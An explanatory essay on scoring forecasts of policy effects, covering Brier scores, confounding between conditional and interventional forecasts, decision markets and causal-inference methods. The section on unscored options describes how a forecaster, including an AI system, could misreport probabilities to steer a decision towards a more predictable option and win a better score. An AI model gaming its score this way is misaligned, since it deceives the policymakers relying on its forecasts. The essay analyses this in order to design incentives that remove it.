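# Scoring AI forecasts of policy effects that take years to appear

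## What would it mean to score a forecast of a policy's effect?

A policy forecast estimates what a law, regulation or treaty will do, such as how many jobs a minimum wage will eliminate or how far a carbon tax will lower emissions. Economists and government analysts have long made such estimates, and AI systems now make them on request. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and expressing the difference as a number. This is routine for forecasts of tomorrow's weather but hard for policy forecasts, because a policy's effects can take years to appear and because the forecast is partly about what would have happened without the policy.

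### Forecasts that can be wrong

A forecast can only be scored if it is definite enough to be wrong, and experts often avoid making such forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, complained at a conference session that experts use hedges like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A probability forecast replaces the hedge with a number, such as a 0.7 chance that the event happens.

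The event needs the same care. Forecasters call the written rule for how and when a question will be settled its resolution criteria. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. For a question about American self-driving-car legislation, the guide's criteria require that the President sign a bill by 31 January 2027 and that the bill give the federal road-safety regulator explicit authority over automated driving. Executive orders and state laws don't count. Without this level of detail, two honest people can watch the same events and record opposite answers.

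### The Brier score, and why it squares the gap

Once the answer is in, the scorer codes it as y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The most common score for a probability p is the Brier score, (p − y)². For a forecast of 0.8:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and the scorer averages over many questions. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

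Squaring the difference between p and y gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A score on which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting their true beliefs is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and y is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so could improve the expected score by exaggerating.

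The leftover term, q(1 − q), comes from chance, and skill can't reduce it. Even a forecaster who has the probability exactly right expects to score 0.21 on such a question, so a score of 0.21 means very little until we compare it with someone else's on the same questions. The choice of scoring rule also matters, because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

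Calibration is a separate virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen with frequency p, so that about 70% of the things called 70% likely come true. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who answers "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. That forecaster lacks what *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls sharpness, the concentration of a forecast on a narrow range of outcomes. Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can judge it from a single one.

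To forecast a quantity, such as a number of incidents, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible values. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for "will the number be at most x?" over every possible x.

### What the effect of a law is

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office. An AI system forecasts that the law will cut serious incidents by 20% within five years.

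A forecast that a law will cut serious AI incidents by 20% compares the number of incidents with the number there would have been without the law, not with today's count. The difference matters because incidents may be rising anyway. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), expect AI incidents to become more frequent as the technology improves. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents this year. Five years after the law passes there are 240, and without the law there would have been 300. The forecast of a 20% cut was exactly right, even though incidents more than doubled.

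A policy's effect is the difference between an outcome with the policy and the same outcome without it, with everything before the decision held equal. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with the policy and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Here the effect is Y(1) − Y(0) = 240 − 300 = −60, a reduction of one fifth. If the law passes, we can observe the 240 but never the 300, which is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the law.

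Only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed, which the statistician Donald Rubin's *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) calls "the fundamental problem facing causal inference". *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the limit as logical and not merely statistical, which seems right, because better record-keeping would make the observed 240 more accurate but provide no observation of the 300. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) sets out the usual solution, which is to estimate an average effect over many cases, some with the treatment and some without, instead of the effect in a single case. This works well with a thousand patients, but a legislature passes a law once, for everyone in its territory, which leaves no untreated group there for comparison.

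### Three questions that sound alike

Let Y be the event that there are fewer than 250 serious incidents in the fifth year from now, and let X be the event that the law passes. Someone who wants to know about the law might ask an AI forecaster any of three questions.

- P(Y) is the plain probability of fewer than 250 incidents. The forecaster takes everything into account, including the chance that the law fails.
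- P(Y|X) is a conditional forecast, the probability of Y given that we observe the law passing.
- P(Y|do(X)) is an interventional forecast, the probability of Y if someone makes the law pass.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) are easy to confuse. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, so P(rain | low reading) is high, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain. Similarly, a legislature may pass a law because things are already going wrong. The law's passage can then be evidence of bad outcomes that the law didn't cause, so P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) differ.

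The effect of the law on the chance of Y is P(Y|do(X)) − P(Y|do(not X)), so a policymaker deciding how to vote needs interventional forecasts. These are also the hardest to score. A forecast of P(Y) can be scored after five years by checking whether Y happened. A forecast of P(Y|X) can be scored the same way if the law passes, and is discarded if it doesn't. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim* that tests built on real events cannot ordinarily resolve P(Y|do(X)), because only one history happens.

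### Late, unseen and few

The incident-reporting law runs into three obstacles, and removing one leaves the others standing.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster unresolved questions, waiting for the outcomes and then scoring the forecasts, which can take months or years. Here it takes five years, by which time the developer will probably have retired the AI system that made the forecast. To avoid the wait, an evaluator might test the system on old laws instead, but this risks leakage, which is any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. The evaluator therefore has to consider the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contains nothing. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026)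 gives the example of a model asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the model's cutoff falls after the question resolved, it may recall the answer.

Even after the wait, no one can observe what would have happened without the law. Suppose the AI system had put a probability of 0.6 on the claim "the law will cut serious incidents by at least 20%". Five years later, its Brier score is (0.6 − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the score is either 0.16 or 0.36. The scorer can't tell which, because they can count the 240 incidents that occurred with the law but not the 300 that would have occurred without it. Economists have good methods for estimating the missing number, but the score is then subject to any errors in the estimate.

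A reporting law makes this worse because it is meant to reveal incidents, so the recorded count may rise while the true count falls. The count also depends on how an incident is defined. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a real law of this type. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it did not cover the OpenAI hack. A scorer using the statute's definition would therefore leave out a case that a scorer using newspaper reports would count.

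Having to wait years for an effect is a different problem from being unable to observe it. A ten-year vaccine trial is slow, but its control group shows what would have happened without the vaccine. Nobody can look up what prices would have done if a central bank had made a different rate decision last month.

Comparable laws are also few. One forecast of one law cannot show whether a forecaster is any good, so we need to score forecasts of many similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three American states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws on the most advanced AI models that include incident reporting. Even if we somehow learned the true effect of all three laws, and an AI system had predicted the direction of each correctly, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

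Even three may overstate the evidence. SB 53 is only about a year old, and Singer and colleagues write that it inspired the other two, so these are closer to copies than to independent trials. They probably also bind many of the same companies. If a developer changes its practices everywhere because of California's law, incidents also fall in states with no such law, and those states are no longer a fair comparison.

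### Why this has become a practical matter

Until recently, a forecast from a top forecaster was so expensive that few people asked for one about a policy. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040, after some philanthropists had started a project against respiratory infections. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 in credits and gave a probability of 7%. A rival company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

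The three answers agree nicely. They might all be wrong, and as Alexander remarks, the ideal test would be to wait until 2040.

AI forecasting systems will take a question about any bill, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It lists FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic as companies that explicitly offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch also sells interventional forecasts. Its product documentation page *Decision* describes a tool that takes a choice, such as funding an organisation at $0, $300,000 or $2 million, and returns a separate forecast for each option. The page distinguishes a conditional forecast, which is about what else is true in worlds where X happens, from a decision forecast, which is about what choosing X would cause.

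It is harder to say whether the tool delivers that. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* explains that the company instructs its ordinary forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will choose soon, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company restricts the tool to cases with a specific decider, who supplies the context and will soon make a choice that is hard to reverse. It gives a committee as an example of a case that goes wrong, because the forecaster starts reasoning about how the decision came about. A legislature is a large committee, so the incident-reporting law falls outside the tool's stated range, though a customer could still enter it. FutureSearch's evidence is the underlying forecaster's track record, including trading results and tournament standings. For the causal answers, it offers its own reading of the system's reasoning,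 which it says "appears to work as well as a great human forecaster providing advice".

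## Why does a conditional forecast not say what a policy would do?

FutureSearch built its decision tool to prevent a particular misreading of conditional forecasts, and its own example shows the danger. In the example, a hypothetical policymaker is deciding whether to back a pause on training the most advanced AI models. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, how likely an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages is if the United States legislates such a pause before the end of 2026, and how likely it is otherwise. Claude answered about 62% with the pause and about 8% without it.

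Claude put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and reasoned that if one did pass, the most likely explanation would be a shock large enough to change a hostile government's mind within weeks. A shock of that size would probably also come with a billion dollars in damage. The 62% is therefore the chance of a disaster in the sort of world where a pause passes, and it could be just as high if the pause prevented some of the damage. Claude's written rationale doesn't support the conclusion that a pause makes a disaster eight times more likely, though a policymaker could easily read the forecast that way. FutureSearch regards it as a well-reasoned conditional forecast and says the problem lies in the question, which seems fair.

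### A law that lowers the risk and appears to raise it

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of occurring, and that the other probabilities depend on whether it does:

| | After a shock | Without a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of disaster without the law | 80% | 7% |
| Chance of disaster with the law | 70% | 5% |

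The law makes disaster less likely whether or not a shock occurs. Out of 10,000 possible futures, 200 have a shock, and the law passes in 100 of those. The law also passes in 49 of the 9,800 futures without a shock, so two thirds of the 149 futures with the law have a shock. Disaster strikes in about 72 of those 149, so the conditional forecast P(disaster | law) is about 49%. Disaster also strikes in about 763 of the 9,851 futures without the law, so P(disaster | no law) is about 8%.

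To find out what the law does, we impose it on all 10,000 futures. The number of shocks stays at 200. Disaster then strikes in 140 futures with a shock and 490 without one, so P(disaster | do(law)) is 6.3%. If we block the law everywhere, the figures are 160 and 686, and the risk is about 8.5%. The law therefore lowers the risk by about two percentage points, yet perfectly accurate conditional forecasts put the risk 41 points higher with the law than without it. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor (here, the shock) influences both the choice and the outcome.

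Scoring the forecasts doesn't expose the problem. If the law passes, a forecaster who said 49% can expect a Brier score of 0.25, while one who said 6.3%, the right answer to the policymaker's question, can expect a worse score of 0.43. Training or selecting AI systems on conditional questions therefore rewards them for moving away from the interventional answer wherever it differs from the conditional one.

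Confounding can also hide an effect. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for the company's conditional tool, two nearly identical branches mean that the condition does not bear on the outcome. This is right if we treat the condition as evidence, but not if we treat it as a cause. Suppose the law passes 1.4% of the time after a shock instead of 50%, and leave everything else alone. Both conditional forecasts now come out at about 8.5%, and the law still cuts the risk to 6.3%. (The same page does send users to the decision tool when they control the condition.)

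The same problem arises in prediction markets, where people bet on an event and others read the price as a probability. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition is not met. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight gave the example of a market on whether carbon emissions will rise over ten years if a climate treaty becomes law. Traders might think a rise is more likely with the treaty than without it, even if they think the treaty does nothing, because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. In this case the outcome causes the policy, so the two are correlated even without a third factor that affects both.

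Dynomight also found a play-money market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. These prices alone do not show whether the no-fly zone itself would raise the risk. It could do so by leading to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, which is the natural explanation and the one Dynomight thinks is probably right. But the same prices would appear if the declaration merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

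### Nobody scores the option that loses

So far the problem has been with the question, and the forecaster has been honest. A separate problem arises when the forecaster can influence the decision. Othman and Sandholm described it in 2010, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a version that uses the Brier score.

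Suppose a legislature will pass whichever of two bills has the higher forecast chance of meeting some target. The true chances are 50% for Bill A and 25% for Bill B, and the forecaster knows both.

- If the forecaster reports honestly, Bill A passes and the expected Brier score is 0.25.
- If the forecaster reports 20% for Bill A and 25% for Bill B, Bill B passes and the expected score is 0.19.

A lower Brier score is better, so the forecaster gains by lying. Bill B's result is easier to predict, and the false 20% forecast for Bill A is never scored because nobody sees what Bill A would have done. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule for the bill that passes, but it fails here because the forecaster can choose which question to be scored on.

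A market can also reward traders for causing a bad decision, because it pays them for improving on the previous price but cancels trades on any option that isn't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is one third. If the trader honestly corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, the solar trades are cancelled and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has almost no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and the trader is paid for correcting its price.

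This might also apply to an AI system, even though the system has no use for the money. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. A system might search over possible predictions and keep the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour systems that steer decisions towards predictable outcomes, even if no developer intended it. Or a system trained only on past events might behave differently once it can influence the outcome. Hudson does not report any of these in forecasters already on sale.

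### Scores that need a die roll

In a decision market, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson's, traders bet on the outcome under each option, and the decision maker picks an option after seeing the prices. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) works out what makes honest forecasting the traders' best strategy. The decision maker must choose at random, with some chance of picking each option, and the scorer must divide the score by the chosen option's probability. If option a has probability d(a) and the ordinary score for its forecast is s, the forecaster receives s/d(a) when the decision maker chooses a, and nothing for the other options.

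Suppose the legislature in the two-bill example now passes the bill with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other bill 10% of the time. The scorer multiplies the Brier score by 10 if the unlikely bill passes, and by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, if the likely one does. On average, each bill's forecast then counts exactly once, even if the forecaster's reports change which bill is likely to pass. An honest forecaster expects 0.25 for Bill A plus 0.19 for Bill B, or 0.44 in total. Falsely reporting 20% for Bill A raises its part to 0.34 and the total to 0.53, so lying now makes the expected score worse.

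The weighting is essential. With the same 90–10 lottery and ordinary Brier scores, the honest forecaster expects 0.24 and the liar 0.20.

Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can be strictly better than every alternative only with the lottery. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not choose, their disagreement never affects what either can expect to receive, so no score can give both of them a positive reason to report the truth about that option.

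Giving an option a small chance in the lottery can make its score extreme if it is chosen, because the score is divided by that chance. The worst Brier score, 1, becomes 10 if the option had a 10% chance and 100 if it had a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues show that the most a market's sponsor can lose grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. An evaluator who only wants to compare AI systems pays no money, but one rare result can still dominate the average score.

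Some decision makers can leave part of a decision to chance. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The team announced in advance that it would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17, with payoffs scaled up by the inverse of the selection probability. Ten of the top 12 replicated, against four of the bottom 12. The correlation between prices and results was 0.5, which was only suggestive evidence by the team's strict threshold. The mechanism can therefore run with real people and money, and its prices carried some information. But repeating a randomly chosen experiment hurts nobody, and whether an old finding is true doesn't depend on whether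 someone decides to test it.

This scheme is harder to apply to treaties, because a government would have to announce, say, a 10% chance of signing whichever treaty looked worse, and then sign it if the random draw selected it. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities they assign to each option, which the weighting requires. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) starts from the same objection and proposes scoring forecasts of observable stand-ins for the consequences, which separates the score from the decision.

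Dynomight suggests a gentler lottery, in which the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, perhaps following the prices. On 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. This deals with both confounding and incentives, because a shock doesn't change the odds that a coin toss imposes a law. In the invented model, traders betting on the coin-toss cases would arrive at 6.3% and 8.5%. The drawback is that a legislature using this method would decide one bill in 20 by chance, and Dynomight hopes NATO never uses it to decide on a no-fly zone.

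Hudson's own proposal avoids the lottery by making forecasters compete. Two or more of them forecast every option, and each one's score is their accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the rest. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the legislature towards an easy-to-predict bill, because the rivals' accuracy improves equally. In the two-bill example, suppose both forecasters report 20% for Bill A when the true probability is 50%. If the legislature goes by the most favourable forecast for each bill, either forecaster can make it switch to Bill A by reporting 50%, and will beat the other by an expected 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score made models more accurate and removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

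But a decision maker can pick the best option without knowing a policy's effect, which is the difference between two branches. Hudson's main result guarantees an honest forecast only for the branch that the decision maker takes. A variant rewards honesty on all branches, but its proof depends heavily on the assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two copies of the same AI model could also share a mistaken belief. Correcting it would improve a copy's score, but neither copy would detect the mistake.

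### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, and researchers call such forecasts performative. Boeken and colleagues use Covid-19 as their example. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and an outbreak always happens without it. Then no forecast can be right. If the forecast is 90%, officials impose distancing and there is no outbreak. If it is 10%, they don't, and the outbreak happens.

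A conditional forecast can stay correct even if officials react to it. "A large outbreak without distancing, a small one with it" is correct whatever officials do. This works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action in the condition. That is plausible for a virus but less so for a financial regulation, where a gloomy forecast could change how investors behave before any legislator votes.

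Even where conditional forecasts are well defined, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably get forecasters to report them honestly when there are no limits on how the forecast may influence the action. In the worst case, an accurate forecast always leads to the action whose result is harder to predict, so a forecaster scores better by misreporting. The paper offers two ways to avoid this problem.

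A decision maker can pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out. The forecaster then benefits most when the decision maker chooses the best option. A small bonus rewards an accurate forecast for the chosen option, but it must be too small to change which option the forecaster prefers. To use this method, the decision maker must state in advance how much every outcome is worth, which legislators seldom agree on, and must know roughly how much the options differ in value. The method also works only if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, so it would not have helped with the training pause.

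The other way out removes the reward for choosing easy questions. A Brier score contains a term for pure chance, q(1 − q), and in the two-bill example the liar gains only by moving from a bill where that term is 0.25 to one where it is 0.19. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of it. If n cases receive the same action and a fraction p̂ of them have the outcome, then the score for a forecast f is

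(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the forecast's squared error. Lying about Bill A then gains the forecaster nothing, but it carries no penalty either, because Bill A never passes. The formula suits an action that officials take many times, such as inspecting a factory. When a legislature passes a law only once, n = 1 and the formula divides by zero. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimator on synthetic data.

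### Getting a causal answer without a lottery

Most of the remaining remedies try to keep background information out of the conditional forecast. A bet from 2025 shows how such information gets in. In a thought experiment from Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and only the coin with the higher price gets flipped. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals which type coin B is.

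Coin A is slightly better, but a bet on coin B is nearly free of risk. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, A gets flipped, and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when Bolton Bailey ran the market on Manifold, a site that uses play money, traders pushed coin B to about 90%. The article objects that the set-up is artificial, since real traders never know the odds exactly and no one schedules a revelation just before the market closes. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker for laws, because months of hearings, news and incidents usually come between a bill's introduction and the vote.

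In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price was badly biased and attributes the bias to the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information arrived and influenced the decision. Hanson recommends announcing the timing of the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the date is uncertain, the market should offer "wait" as a third option at each possible decision time. This would help a great deal in the invented model. By the day of the vote everyone knows whether a shock has occurred, so the forecasts would be 70% against 80%, or 5% against 7%, and in both cases the difference has the right sign. The remaining bias would come from whatever the legislators know and the forecaster doesn't.

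FutureSearch's four conditions for a decision forecast serve much the same purpose. A decision that comes soon leaves little time for new information, and a single decider who supplies the context reveals less by choosing. The decision should also be hard to reverse, because if it is easy to undo, "no pause this month" may only mean a pause next month, which makes the two branches harder to tell apart. Making a grant meets all four conditions, since one funder decides in the current round and can't easily recover the money. A legislative pause fits them badly, and FutureSearch notes that it did not fix its own opening example.

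The rest of the method is a prompt telling the forecaster to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical and to count every later consequence, including other people's reactions. FutureSearch also warns that "the effect" of a donation has no single meaning, since it could cover only the money, or also the other donors the money attracts or the advice that comes with it. The effect of a law is ambiguous in the same way, so a scorer would have to define it in the resolution criteria. This issue has not yet come up in practice, because FutureSearch has published no accuracy test of the causal answers.

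A simpler step is to ask about damage two years after a vote next month, which rules out the possibility that the damage caused the vote, but not that something else caused both. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who buys a company out of spite, fires its terrible chief executive and then ruins the firm. A forecast that the share price will fall after the firing is correct, but it makes the executive look good because it doesn't show that the billionaire caused both the firing and the fall.

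Natural experiments rely on randomness that already occurs in the world. Hanson has suggested a market on the consequences of an election that pays out only if the vote is nearly tied, so that something close to chance picks the winner. The same design could be used for a bill that passes or fails by one vote. But the closeness of a vote may itself affect what happens afterward. In Dynomight's example, one candidate responds to a narrow defeat by undermining the result, and riots follow that a clear defeat would not have caused. Likewise, a narrowly ratified treaty may be less well enforced than one with broad support. Close votes are also rare, so even a good market of this kind would seldom produce a score.

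The remedy that depends most on AI is to add background variables. Alexander, reporting conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones. In the invented model a single variable is enough. Ask for the risk with and without the law after a shock, and again without a shock. Then weight the answers by how common shocks are, regardless of whether the law passes:

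- with the law: 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.3%
- without the law: 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 7% ≈ 8.5%

These match the interventional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a human panel about, but asking an AI system about all of them only costs more money.

Choosing the variables is the hard part. Dynomight objects that the forecaster must include everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy influences. Leaving out the shock brings back the 49%. Adding "developers stop their largest training runs" would be the opposite mistake, because a pause works by making them stop, and holding that fixed removes the effect we want to measure.

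Finer questions are also harder to check. In the invented model, the law passes without a shock in only 49 of 10,000 futures, so the forecast for that case could rarely be scored, yet it carries 98% of the weight in the answer. Alexander writes that at least one company already tries something like this, and that no studies show how well it works. An evaluator would need to see both branches to test it directly, as Lee and colleagues can by running a simulated world twice.

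## How is a past policy's effect measured, and how reliable is that answer?

Measuring a past policy's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it, because that outcome can't be observed. Forecasts are then scored using this estimate. Several standard methods produce one by substituting something observable for the missing outcome, and each relies on an assumption about that substitute.

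### Filling in the missing outcome

The safest way to estimate what would have happened without a policy is a randomised trial. Suppose a labour inspectorate oversees 2,000 factories and picks 1,000 of them at random for stricter inspections. Because the choice doesn't depend on how dangerous a factory is, the two groups would have had about the same accident rate without the stricter inspections. If the factories with stricter inspections average 4.2 accidents over the next year and the others average 5.0, the estimated effect is −0.8 accidents per factory. This assumes that stricter inspections at one factory don't affect accidents at another, and that factories don't drop out of the data for reasons connected with the inspections. Chance may still have put slightly safer factories in one group. The standard error measures the typical size of the resulting error in the estimate, and it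 shrinks as the number of factories grows.

Governments rarely assign laws at random. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) scores AI forecasts against 39 recent papers, 37 of which used some form of randomisation. The other two, on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, look most like studies of legislation.

Both of those papers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the outcome changed where the policy applied with how much it changed elsewhere. Here are some invented counts of serious AI incidents:

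| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a reporting law | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| State without one | 80 | 120 | +40 |

The law seems to have added 30 incidents if we look only at the first state, and 10 if we compare the two states only in the second year. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second state's increase of 40 from the first state's increase of 30, which gives an estimate that the law prevented 10 incidents. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law the first state would also have gained 40 incidents and reached 140. Nobody can check this for the year after the law. Analysts usually check whether the two states moved together in earlier years, which is reassuring if they did but doesn't prove that they would have continued to.

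"Parallel" can mean that, without the law, incidents in both states would have risen by the same number or by the same percentage. Incidents in the second state rose by 40, or 50%. If the first state would also have risen by 40, it would have reached 140, and the law prevented 10 incidents, a cut of 7%. If it would have risen by 50%, it would have reached 150, and the law prevented 20 incidents, a cut of 13%.

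The comparison also fails if developers change their practices everywhere, as may happen with California's law. Suppose this prevented six incidents in the second state. Without the law, that state's count would have risen by 46 instead of 40, so the law prevented 16 incidents in the first state, but the method finds only 10. Morgenstern (2018) warns of this problem in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, for cases where regulated and unregulated firms sell in the same market. Researchers can avoid it by taking the comparison group from an unrelated industry, though those firms may have different trends.

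Morgenstern describes a study that used this kind of comparison to examine a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on pulp and paper mills. Chloroform releases fell almost exactly as the agency had predicted. Other volatile organic compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and fine particles did not fall significantly, although the agency had expected them to. A forecaster's score on this rule would depend heavily on which pollutant the question named.

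When no single place follows the same trend as the one that adopted the policy, the synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of several places. In another invented example, a state records 50, 58 and 65 incidents in the three years before its law. State B records 40, 44 and 60, and State C records 80, 100 and 80. A mix of 75% B and 25% C matches the first state exactly in all three years. In the year after the law, B has 64 incidents and C has 112, so the mix has 76. The state with the law has 61, so the estimated effect is −15 incidents.

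This assumes that the weights that matched the past would also have matched the future without the law. With dozens of states to mix and only three years to match, a perfect fit may be luck, so analysts want a long record from before the policy. They also run the same procedure on states that passed no law. If gaps of 15 are common among those states, the −15 is only weak evidence that the law had an effect.

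If there is nothing to compare with, an analyst can project the earlier trend forward. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, did this to build a test for AI models from five rule changes to the fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They fitted a statistical model to the activity before each change and projected it forward as the no-policy baseline. They counted an outcome as an increase or a decrease if it ended up more than 20% above or below the baseline. Four outcomes, five rule changes and two time windows gave 40 questions. The test's answer key also reflects anything else that happened on Weibo in those weeks, so Fan and colleagues don't claim that the policies caused the increases or decreases.

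### A treaty that every country joined

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has since joined, so none stayed out to serve as a comparison. Countries that joined late are a poor comparison because the treaty restricted trade with them until they joined.

An estimate of the treaty's effect therefore depends on an assumption about how CFC use would have changed without it. Suppose a country used 100 units in 1986 and 20 units in 1996. If use would have stayed level without the treaty, the treaty reduced use in 1996 by 80 units. If use would have grown by 3% a year, the reduction was 114 units. If manufacturers would have halved their use anyway by moving to substitutes, the reduction was 30 units.

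The last case is hard to rule out. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that in 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a substitute coolant, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. The treaty may have caused that innovation, or may only have coincided with part of it. Harrington and colleagues point out that a cheap new technology can make a rule cost less than expected even if the rule didn't produce the technology.

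The score also depends on which version of a forecast is used. The official American analysis of 1986 generally overestimated the treaty's costs. A 1988 revision, made after industry had spent two years looking hard for alternatives, was more accurate. Harrington and colleagues score the 1986 version because it had more influence on the American decision to sign. That seems right for judging advice to a policymaker, but scoring the 1988 version would give the same government a better mark.

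The choice of comparison can change the sign of a policy's measured effect. The American acid rain programme capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade permits. Harrington and colleagues note that the advance estimates missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, because of railway deregulation and other outside causes. A before-and-after comparison would credit those tons to the programme. A study that Morgenstern summarises compared the programme with a version in which plants could not trade permits. It found that health damage in 2002 would have been several billion dollars lower without trading, because trading moved permits from plants in the west to plants near larger populations in the east. Compared with that alternative, the programme did harm, but this is not evidence that the cap itself made people sicker. A forecasting question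 about "the effect of the programme" would have to specify the alternative.

### What an imperfect key does to a score

Suppose the comparison is sound, and the only remaining problem is noise. Call the forecast f, the true effect τ and the study's estimate τ̂. The scorer wants to know (f − τ)² but can only calculate (f − τ̂)². If the estimate is right on average, and its error is unrelated to the forecast, then

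expected (f − τ̂)² = (f − τ)² + SE²,

where SE is the standard error and SE² is the sampling variance. The study's error is as likely to move the estimate towards the forecast as away from it, so the cross term in the square averages to zero and only the error's own variance is left. The scorer can subtract it.

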